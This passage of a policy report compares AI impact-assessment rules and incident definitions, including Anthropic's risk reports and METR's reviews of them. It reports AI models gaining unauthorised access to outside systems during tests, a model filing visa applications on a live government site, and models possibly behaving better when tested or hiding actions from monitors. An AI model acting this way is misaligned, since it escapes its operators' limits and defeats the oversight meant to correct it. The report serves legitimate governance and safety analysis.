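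Article 27 specifies what an assessment must contain but not how to carry it out. It sets no severity scale, no minimum level of testing and no result that would bar a deployer from going ahead. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposes key elements for a model template to partly fill this gap. The AI Office also has to produce a template questionnaire, which was still in development in mid-2026 according to *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a guide by the software vendor Aona AI.

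After the assessment, the deployer sends the completed template to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products under the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* describes this as notifying the authority of the results, so the deployer does not need approval. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities must also put a summary of the findings in an EU database.

Article 27 would therefore give the housing agency more freedom than Canada's directive does. Without a score to work toward, the agency could write a thoughtful assessment suited to its own claimants, or write a vague one and launch the system the next day. The quality of assessments will depend largely on how detailed the template is and whether the authorities read what they receive.

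### US federal agencies and South Korea

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum defines a use of AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Software that suspended federal benefits would very likely qualify.

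Before deploying such a system, an agency has to test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using high-impact systems that did not. On paper this is stricter than Article 27, which has no such requirement.

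However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The agency also decides whether a system is high-impact. It could argue that a suspension score is not a principal basis for a caseworker's decision because it is only one input. Canada's wording, "makes or supports", leaves less room for that argument.

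South Korea's AI Basic Act has a weaker requirement: a company that offers high-impact AI, for example to screen loan or job applicants, only has to make an effort to assess its impact. Public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed. This may encourage companies that sell to the state to do assessments, but a private lender that builds its own software has little to gain from it.

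### Colorado's repeal

Colorado had the broadest plan in the United States to make private companies assess AI, but dropped it before it took effect. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, manage risks, complete impact assessments, review their systems each year and publish summaries, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked for changes from the start, and the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 he signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which does not require impact assessments. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed the final text by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6.

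Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to complaints that the old act was complex and burdensome, and to a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI to block it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites pressure from the Trump administration, which wanted to override state AI laws, and the EU's decision in May to delay its own rules.

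From 1 January 2027, unless the x.AI case delays it, the new law will give rights to individuals instead. A company or other deployer must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job, a loan or a public benefit. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role. They can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give deployers documentation on known limitations and risks. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the office must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before acting.

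These rights could help a single claimant more than an impact assessment would. A family whose payment had stopped could ask someone with the power to restore it to review the evidence. But each family would see only its own case, and the new law doesn't require anyone to count the errors across all claimants, which is how someone would find out that irregular wages are the cause. The attorney general might spot the pattern if enough people complained. The law also excludes certain fraud-prevention uses, so it might not cover software like the housing agency's at all.

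Business groups still consider the replacement too burdensome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Crenshaw also complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. That complaint is fair, though nobody has published a good estimate of the harm that assessments would prevent either.

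### Who decides what counts as an impact

The questions in an impact assessment determine what the assessor looks for. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguish harms, which people suffer, from impacts, the measures institutions use to stand in for harms. They argue that officials, companies and experts construct impacts, rather than discover them, when they decide what to measure and who will judge the result. If the people who suffer the harm have no part in these decisions, an organisation can score well on every measure while the harm continues.

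The employment insurance assessment fits this argument. The harm is a person living on less money than the law entitles them to. The form recorded this harm as "little to no impact" on economic interests, worth one point out of 30, while the department's connections to other IT systems were worth four. Even in the current version of the tool, the data section is worth slightly more than the impact section, 55 points to 52.

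One reply is that regulators need measures of some kind. An official comparing a benefits system with a border-control system needs common terms, and any choice of terms will leave something out. Metcalf and colleagues would accept this, since they want better-constructed impacts rather than none. They propose giving affected communities a say in what the assessment measures.

Canada has moved a little in this direction. Consultation was worth 2 of the 46 mitigation points in the older version of its tool and is now worth 10 of 77. But a department can still reach the 62 points it needs for the deduction without earning any consultation points, because the other mitigation questions are worth 67. Consulting claimants also takes time, and a few volunteers may not represent everyone.

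Publishing assessments partly answers the same critique, because a badly constructed impact does more damage in a document that outsiders cannot read. Anyone can read the department's answers, see that it repeated one paragraph six times, and dispute its claim that unemployed people are not particularly vulnerable.

### Assessments inside companies

Selbst (2021) argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that because only the builders of a system know enough to assess it, a regulator has to rely on their cooperation and leave them some discretion. Companies will use that discretion in their own interest. Their lawyers want to avoid written admissions and their managers want to ship the product, so they tend to turn an open question about social harm into a checklist that protects the company.

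Selbst distinguishes two aims of requiring impact assessments. The first is to make companies think about harm early enough to change the design, which Selbst expects to be difficult in the short term for the reasons above. The second is to produce records that show lawmakers how companies build systems and where they make mistakes. Even imperfect compliance serves this second aim, because mediocre records still give lawmakers more information than they would otherwise have. Selbst suggests that the practice may also change the industry's culture over time, making companies more willing to comply.

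The weakness in this defence is that lawmakers can learn from the records only if someone outside the company sees them. They will also learn less if the records are superficial, and the lawyers who weaken the assessment will weaken the records too.

Older evidence from privacy law suggests that the organisation doing an assessment makes a large difference to how well it is done. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, compared two US departments that the same statute required to assess the privacy risks of putting radio chips in travel documents. The State Department's assessment of its new passports was cursory, while the Department of Homeland Security took the task much more seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference partly to privacy experts with standing inside Homeland Security and partly to outside scrutiny. Two cases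 can't prove this, and both departments were public bodies without a profit motive. Still, the comparison gives reason to ask who in a company will write the assessment and whether that person can delay a launch.

### When companies decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the best-studied example of a related requirement. It requires a yearly independent bias audit of software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other criterion. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that definition.

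For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. If the law covered all 391 employers, the compliance rate would be below 5%, but nobody outside the companies knows how many it covers. An employer that posts no audit may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that its managers rely on the score too little for the law to apply. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

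In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of New York City's first two years of enforcing the law. The city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about hiring software in that time. Misrouted calls may be one reason, as three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such software never reached the right department. City officials had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies.

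New York requires bias audits, so the findings apply only partly to impact assessments. But the same coverage problem arises wherever an organisation judges whether a law applies to it, as US federal agencies do when they classify a system as high-impact. A simple remedy would be to require every organisation that uses such software to publish a short statement, and those that think they are exempt to explain why. Under a similar rule in the EU AI Act, a provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must document its reasons.

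Government bodies have not always done better. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked how far US agencies had carried out two executive orders and a statute on AI. From public information, they could verify that agencies had met fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements. Nearly half of the agencies examined had not published the required list of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. An agency that has not listed its systems is unlikely to have assessed them all. The study predates the 2025 memorandum, and some agencies may have complied without saying so publicly.

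These studies count documents, so they don't show whether an assessment has ever changed or stopped a system. Canadian departments complete the form once during design and again before launch, so comparing the two versions could show which risks a department had reduced in between. However, departments have to publish only the final version, and only for systems that are about to go into use. If a department abandoned a project because of an assessment, the public would probably never hear of it.

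## Catastrophic-risk assessments by frontier developers

The housing agency could estimate its error rate because it had 40,000 old claims to test the software on. A developer assessing whether its model could help kill many people has no such record, because no AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe. That absence is weak evidence of safety. Under a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If the housing software had flagged none of the 38,000 correct claims, the agency could be fairly sure that the software wrongly flags fewer than one in 12,000. Three years without an AI catastrophe show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below one a year. This estimate also assumes that the risk stays constant, but developers replace their models every few months.

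In a catastrophic-risk assessment, the developer has to argue about a harm that nobody has seen. It can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that the model would not try, or that safeguards would stop it in time. The evidence comes from tests of the model's capabilities, studies of its behavior, and trials of the safeguards. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power call this kind of written argument a safety case.

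### What California counts as catastrophic

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to a very large loss. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
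- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

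Many serious harms fall outside this definition. Software that wrongly stopped benefits for 100,000 families would not qualify, even if many of them lost their homes. Read literally, the definition would also exclude a $2 billion ransomware attack if a criminal directed the model at every step, because it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without human oversight.

### What the public sees and what the state sees

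| Document | Who writes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | At or before release | The public |
| Summary of the model's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | At or before release | The public |
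| Summary of assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The statute lets the developer choose the thresholds. It also sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

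A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, which gives it a reason to promise little in that document and make its more ambitious promises elsewhere. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy it wrote for itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over this between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin called the compliance framework weaker and complained that it contained nothing binding on internal use, while Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

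The confidential summaries matter because developers need not publish a report on a model that only their own staff use. The statute requires public reports only upon deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. Developers file the summaries through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES must limit access to staff who need to know. The statute requires Cal OES to review incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries.

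Developers can also redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

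The provider begins by identifying the systemic risks. The Code always requires it to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. SB 53 has no equivalent of the manipulation category. The provider must also look for other risks, such as those to public health and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to disable hospital computers.

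The developer then analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, for example from past incidents and interviews with experts, and it tests the model. It uses this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Monitoring after release adds to the evidence.

Next, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers it has defined in advance, mainly by capability. One tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If the model failed all 20 tests but came close in three, the provider could not simply declare it below the tier. The Code requires a safety margin, partly because testers may not have got the best performance out of the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and reassess the model, restrict it, or keep it off the market.

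Finally, the provider sends a model report to the AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim report. The report has to justify the decision to release the model and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The public gets at most a summary. A separate commitment covers serious incidents.

As written, the Code is stricter than SB 53 because an assessment's result can prevent a release. But the provider still defines the tiers and judges whether its model has reached them. In Canada the government wrote the scoring rules, so a department cannot change the scale, though it can misreport its answers. Whether the Code's tiers restrain providers depends on the AI Office's willingness to challenge those tiers.

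### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a practice run for the company's later reports, judged that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic began a regular series with the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). The second edition, for August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July.

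Its longest argument concerns misalignment, roughly meaning that a model is working towards something a fully informed, reasonable person would clearly object to. The argument mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, a change SiliconANGLE attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company thought its individual claims supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

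Anthropic divides misalignment into problems it knows about, unknown problems that would show up across many situations, and unknown problems that appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = chance that the problem exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total is the sum of these products, plus allowances for deliberately engineered misalignment and for routes to catastrophe that Anthropic has not thought of. Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition. Nobody can measure the factors directly, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking each one is small.

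Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Anthropic also argues that a catastrophe would require a model to get many difficult things right in a row, which current models cannot do.

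Most of the other claims depend on the claim that the model cannot hide what it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean test results persuade Anthropic that there is only a 1% chance of a hidden problem, and that monitoring would prevent 90% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1% of the worst case. If the model can hide what it does, both factors rise, because clean test results are weaker evidence and monitoring catches less. With a 10% chance of a hidden problem and monitoring that prevents only 10% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9% of the worst case, which is 90 times higher.

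### How well the steps held

The capability step held up best. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the report, thinks the models probably did lack strong covert capabilities, though this will become less true over time. A model able to hide its abilities might also hide them during tests, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

The argument that the models would not try is weaker. Anthropic points to its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, and alignment assessments of the models themselves. But a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this worry in March in its review of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic underestimates it, especially since a dangerously misaligned model would have the most reason to behave well when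 tested. The August report also discloses that some training put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning. That pressure could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, making it less useful as evidence.

Anthropic's argument about safeguards is that a misaligned model would probably have to make many harmful attempts, some of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and the company would then fix the problem. More attempts make detection more likely if each has an independent chance of being caught. At 10% per attempt, the chance of catching at least one is 27% after three attempts and 88% after twenty. But if the monitoring misses a whole area of activity, it won't catch any attempts there, however many the model makes.

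*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including the fourth case, from January. Anthropic found that case in August while gathering transcripts for METR. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as severe. The incidents show that the company can overlook serious behaviour for months, but they do not disprove its claims about monitoring everyday internal use, because they took place in tests built by an outside partner.

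Anthropic's list of possible routes to catastrophe is also open to doubt. It considered eight, including sabotaged safety research, a model copying itself to outside computers, and interference in government decisions. Mowshowitz objects that these mostly require deliberate harm, whereas much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach was a side effect of the models pursuing other goals. Ruling out the eight routes is reassuring only if they are representative of the unlisted ones.

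### METR's review and Anthropic's response

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

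This conclusion is much less reassuring than Anthropic's, though the rating is the same. A company can strengthen its safeguards as its models improve, but a low rating that depends on the models' limitations becomes harder to justify with each more capable model.

The review was fairly light, however. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its claims against the company's logs. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change METR's conclusions. Anthropic does not seem to have published a detailed reply. Before the review came out, the company had announced new terms giving independent evaluators more access to information, but METR had taken on this review under the old terms.

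METR found the same gap between conclusion and evidence in Anthropic's assessments of automated research, which cover the risk that AI could speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February edition that this risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

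METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which SiliconANGLE describes as progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that the models had not crossed it. It had also reworded the threshold since the previous report. Mowshowitz expects frontier developers to modify a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which defeats the purpose of agreeing on the rule in advance.

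METR had far more access for this second review, but readers cannot examine much of what it saw. METR disclosed in the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

### At release or on a schedule

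SB 53 and the Code of Practice both tie their most detailed reports to a model's release. That timing suits the housing software, which cannot harm a claimant until somebody switches it on, but a frontier model can do damage while it is still inside the company. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, so it would never have had a release report.

Evaluators also have little time to test models before release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release. It used five tasks and stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

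A scheduled assessment can examine the whole company rather than a single model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed four-week period, regardless of what the companies were releasing. Scheduled reports can also disclose failures that have little to do with any one model. Anthropic's August report revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. But the filters were still not running on those chats when the February edition came out, so regular reporting does not guarantee that a company will find such a failure quickly.

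The main drawback of a schedule is delay. Anthropic published the August report a month after its cut-off date. By the time METR's misalignment review appeared in October, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which the August report did not cover. SiliconANGLE reports that editions appear every three to six months, so a model introduced just after a cut-off could be in use for more than half a year before a report discussed it. Anthropic has sometimes filled the gap with a separate assessment, as it did in April with *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

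A better rule would require regular reports, plus an extra assessment before staff begin widely using any new model that is much more capable than the last. California comes fairly close. Its quarterly summaries cover internal use, and developers' frameworks must describe how they review their assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. But developers can propose a different schedule, and the public never sees the summaries. The Code generally requires signatories to update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but only for models already on the market.

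## What counts as an AI incident, a hazard and a near miss

A harm assessment can cover any harm the assessor thinks of, but a duty to report needs a definition of the event that triggers it. Wei and Heim looked for a consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025 and found none. The main disagreement is over whether someone must have been harmed or whether it is enough that someone could have been.

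### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies, separates actual harm from potential harm. Its definitions took more than 18 months of discussion, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, put it, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms:

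- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss

An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the harm has not happened but plausibly could. Incidents and hazards each have a serious version. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The next level up is a disaster, which the OECD defines as an incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

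A near miss is an event that could have led to an incident but did not. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, but a hazard can also be an ongoing circumstance in which nothing has happened yet. If tests before launch show that the housing software wrongly flags a fifth of claimants with irregular wages whose claims are correct, that flaw is a hazard. If the live software then stops a family's payment by mistake, but a caseworker restores it before the money is due, that is a near miss. If the family misses its rent, that is an incident, and an eviction would probably make it a serious one. Several hundred missed rent payments might also amount to a serious incident, because the OECD allows small incidents to be added together.

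These definitions are very broad. They cover deliberate misuse, damage to an organisation's reputation, and harm from building a system that nobody has used yet, such as copyright infringement during training. This breadth suits an organisation that wants to observe harm worldwide, but a legal duty with the same scope might require a company to report every chatbot reply that distressed someone. The OECD leaves each country to decide which incidents and hazards to address, and the American and European reporting laws cover only a small part of this range.

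Other researchers count some events that cause no harm as incidents. Wei and Heim include near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, does not require even a near miss. A developer would write a safety case about national security before releasing a model, and an incident would be "any event which weakens a claim made in" that case. For example, if the case relied on a monitor to catch attempts to steal the model, and the monitor failed for a week, the failure would be an incident even if nobody had tried to steal it.

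This definition connects the two duties well, because the assessment determines what the developer has to report. But it also gives developers a reason to write vague safety cases, which contain few claims that an event could weaken.

### A common form for reports

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turned the OECD's definitions into a form that any country could use. They collected 88 possible questions from four sources, including the OECD's portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, who is reporting, how severe the event was, what type of harm it involved, and how the AI system was related to it.

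The last question has the most useful answers. One can answer that the system directly caused the incident, contributed to it, or failed to act. Other options include human error and a category that combines over-reliance with intentional misuse. People can choose more than one. In the housing case, the software directly caused the suspensions, but if a caseworker kept one in place without reading the file, that would be over-reliance.

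The severity scale runs from hazard to disaster and has no separate entry for a near miss. Anyone counting hazards from these forms would therefore mix near misses with standing risks, unless they also read the descriptions.

The date, the name of the AI system and the name of the company behind it are all optional. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and a claimant whose payment has stopped may not know which software stopped it. But an authority can't warn other cities about a product it can't identify. Perset and colleagues allow countries to make more questions mandatory, and any country that uses the form for reports from providers should require these three answers.

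### What the databases count

Two public collections apply definitions like these to real events. One is the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative that grew out of a spreadsheet begun in 2018. Its *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at a federal workshop in May, explains why the founders chose the word "incident". "Accident" and "failure" leave out intentional harm, and "hazard" does not describe an event.

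The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, so near misses count. Alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected is classed as an "issue". The database gives the example of research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software, which is not an incident because nobody has yet exploited the weakness.

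The words "alleged" and "implicated" set a low threshold for inclusion. The editors record what public documents allege without judging whether it is true. In one recent entry, an AI note-taker reportedly added false drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. In another, a Californian police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing, although the reader seems to have worked as designed.

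In late September 2026, the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed incident 1,697 and report 7,977 as the newest. Reports outnumber incidents because several news articles can describe the same event. Both figures are serial numbers, which can have gaps, so the true totals may be lower.

The entries are also not numbered in the order the events happened. In mid-September the editors added a Kansas police case that a local broadcaster had covered in October 2022, and a 2024 knife attack in Zurich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. A graph of entries by date added would therefore partly reflect how the editors spent their time.

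The other collection is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find incidents and hazards in news articles. The OECD calls it a monitor of "media discourse". The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. For example, if incident coverage rises by half while all AI coverage doubles, the share falls by a quarter. Neither trend shows whether AI is doing more harm, because both also depend on what journalists choose to write about.

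Journalists tend to write about harm that involves an identifiable victim, a famous company or a strange story. Late rent for several hundred families, spread across a city and a few months, may never make the news. Near misses are even less likely to be reported, since often only the company knows about them. In an early classification of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, coders found 41 cases of harm and only 15 near misses, and could not classify the other 44.

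Using a second tracker does not necessarily fix this. MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by severity and cause, so it has the same gaps. These collections are good evidence of the kinds of harm AI can do, but not of how often it happens.

### When the AI system is the source

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, defines an "SI control incident", which does not require harm. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

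A control incident has three elements:

1. One or more agents take significant actions.
2. The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed them.
3. The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or keep humans in charge.

A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that made a control incident imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not become one.

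The guidance distinguishes a control incident, which has an AI system as its source, from a cybersecurity incident, which has a system or information as its target. The Hugging Face breach was both, because OpenAI's models were the source and Hugging Face's infrastructure was the target. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident, but not necessarily a cybersecurity incident. A person who steals a model causes only a cybersecurity incident, in which the AI system is the target.

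In May, NIST's *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had outlined a similar division between attacks on AI systems and harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. The control incident is narrower than the second category because it excludes misuse, but broader because it does not require harm.

The guidance does not specify how large an action must be to count as significant, and it leaves a severity scale for future work. The agencies' descriptions also differ. An NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. An agent that switched off its own monitoring inside a sealed test would be a control incident under the guidance but might not be one under the press release.

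The last three of the guidance's ten practices are about reporting and ask companies to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance also sets up channels for reporting near misses to the three agencies. All of this is voluntary, so the company decides whether an action was significant enough to report.

| Term | What must have happened | Does it require harm? |
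|---|---|---|
| Incident (OECD) | An AI system led to one of the four harms | Yes |
| Hazard (OECD) | An event or circumstance could plausibly lead to one of those harms | No |
| Incident (AI Incident Database) | A public document alleges harm or near harm involving an AI system | No, near harm is enough |
| Control incident (US guidance) | An agent took significant uninstructed action that breached its operator's limits | No |
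| Control near miss (US guidance) | An event made a control incident imminent or reasonably foreseeable | No |

"Near miss" can mean an event one step away from harm, which is the OECD's sense, or one step away from a breach of the operator's limits, which might itself be harmless. The second kind is a control near miss. If an agent repeatedly tries to reach a forbidden website and a filter blocks it, the company has a control near miss, but several more things might still have to go wrong before anyone is hurt.

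### Four hard cases

The table shows how three of these definitions would probably classify four difficult cases.

| Case | OECD | AI Incident Database | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent files visa applications on a live government site | Hazard, as a near miss | Incident, as near harm | Probably |
| A user talks a chatbot out of its safety rules | Incident if harm follows, otherwise hazard | Incident if harm or near harm follows, otherwise issue | No |
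| A hiring model is biased, but only the totals show it | Incident | Issue until somebody detects the bias, then incident | No |
| A person dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | Incident if the chatbot contributed | Incident once somebody publicly alleges a link | Probably not |

An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. According to Hoefer, it turned to the real form because its practice copy had failed to load. The State Department said its systems were never compromised, so the only effects were some junk records and perhaps some wasted staff time. The causes were the broken practice page, a test environment that let the model reach the live site, and the model's decision to carry on.

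Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, and that seems right, though someone could argue that one incomplete form is not a significant action. It is harder to say when it happened, because it could be one incident that began in May or 20 separate ones. If a law counted the first application as an incident and the company had noticed it at once, an early report might have prevented the August applications.

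A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of them, that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot and has it write a convincing fake message from a bank. Nobody is harmed until days later, when a customer believes the message and sends money. The user's intent is the main cause of the harm, and the chatbot's weak safeguards contribute to it. The company that runs the chatbot could see the jailbreak in its logs, but it would probably never learn of the theft. The bank would, though it might never know that AI was involved.

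The federal guidance treats actions directed by an adversary as instructed, so a jailbreak is not a control incident. This makes sense for finding causes, since a model that follows a criminal's instructions needs different fixes from one that escapes its controls on its own. But a reporting system built only around control incidents would miss successful misuse. Hoefer notes that the White House's AI task force is also looking at jailbreaks.

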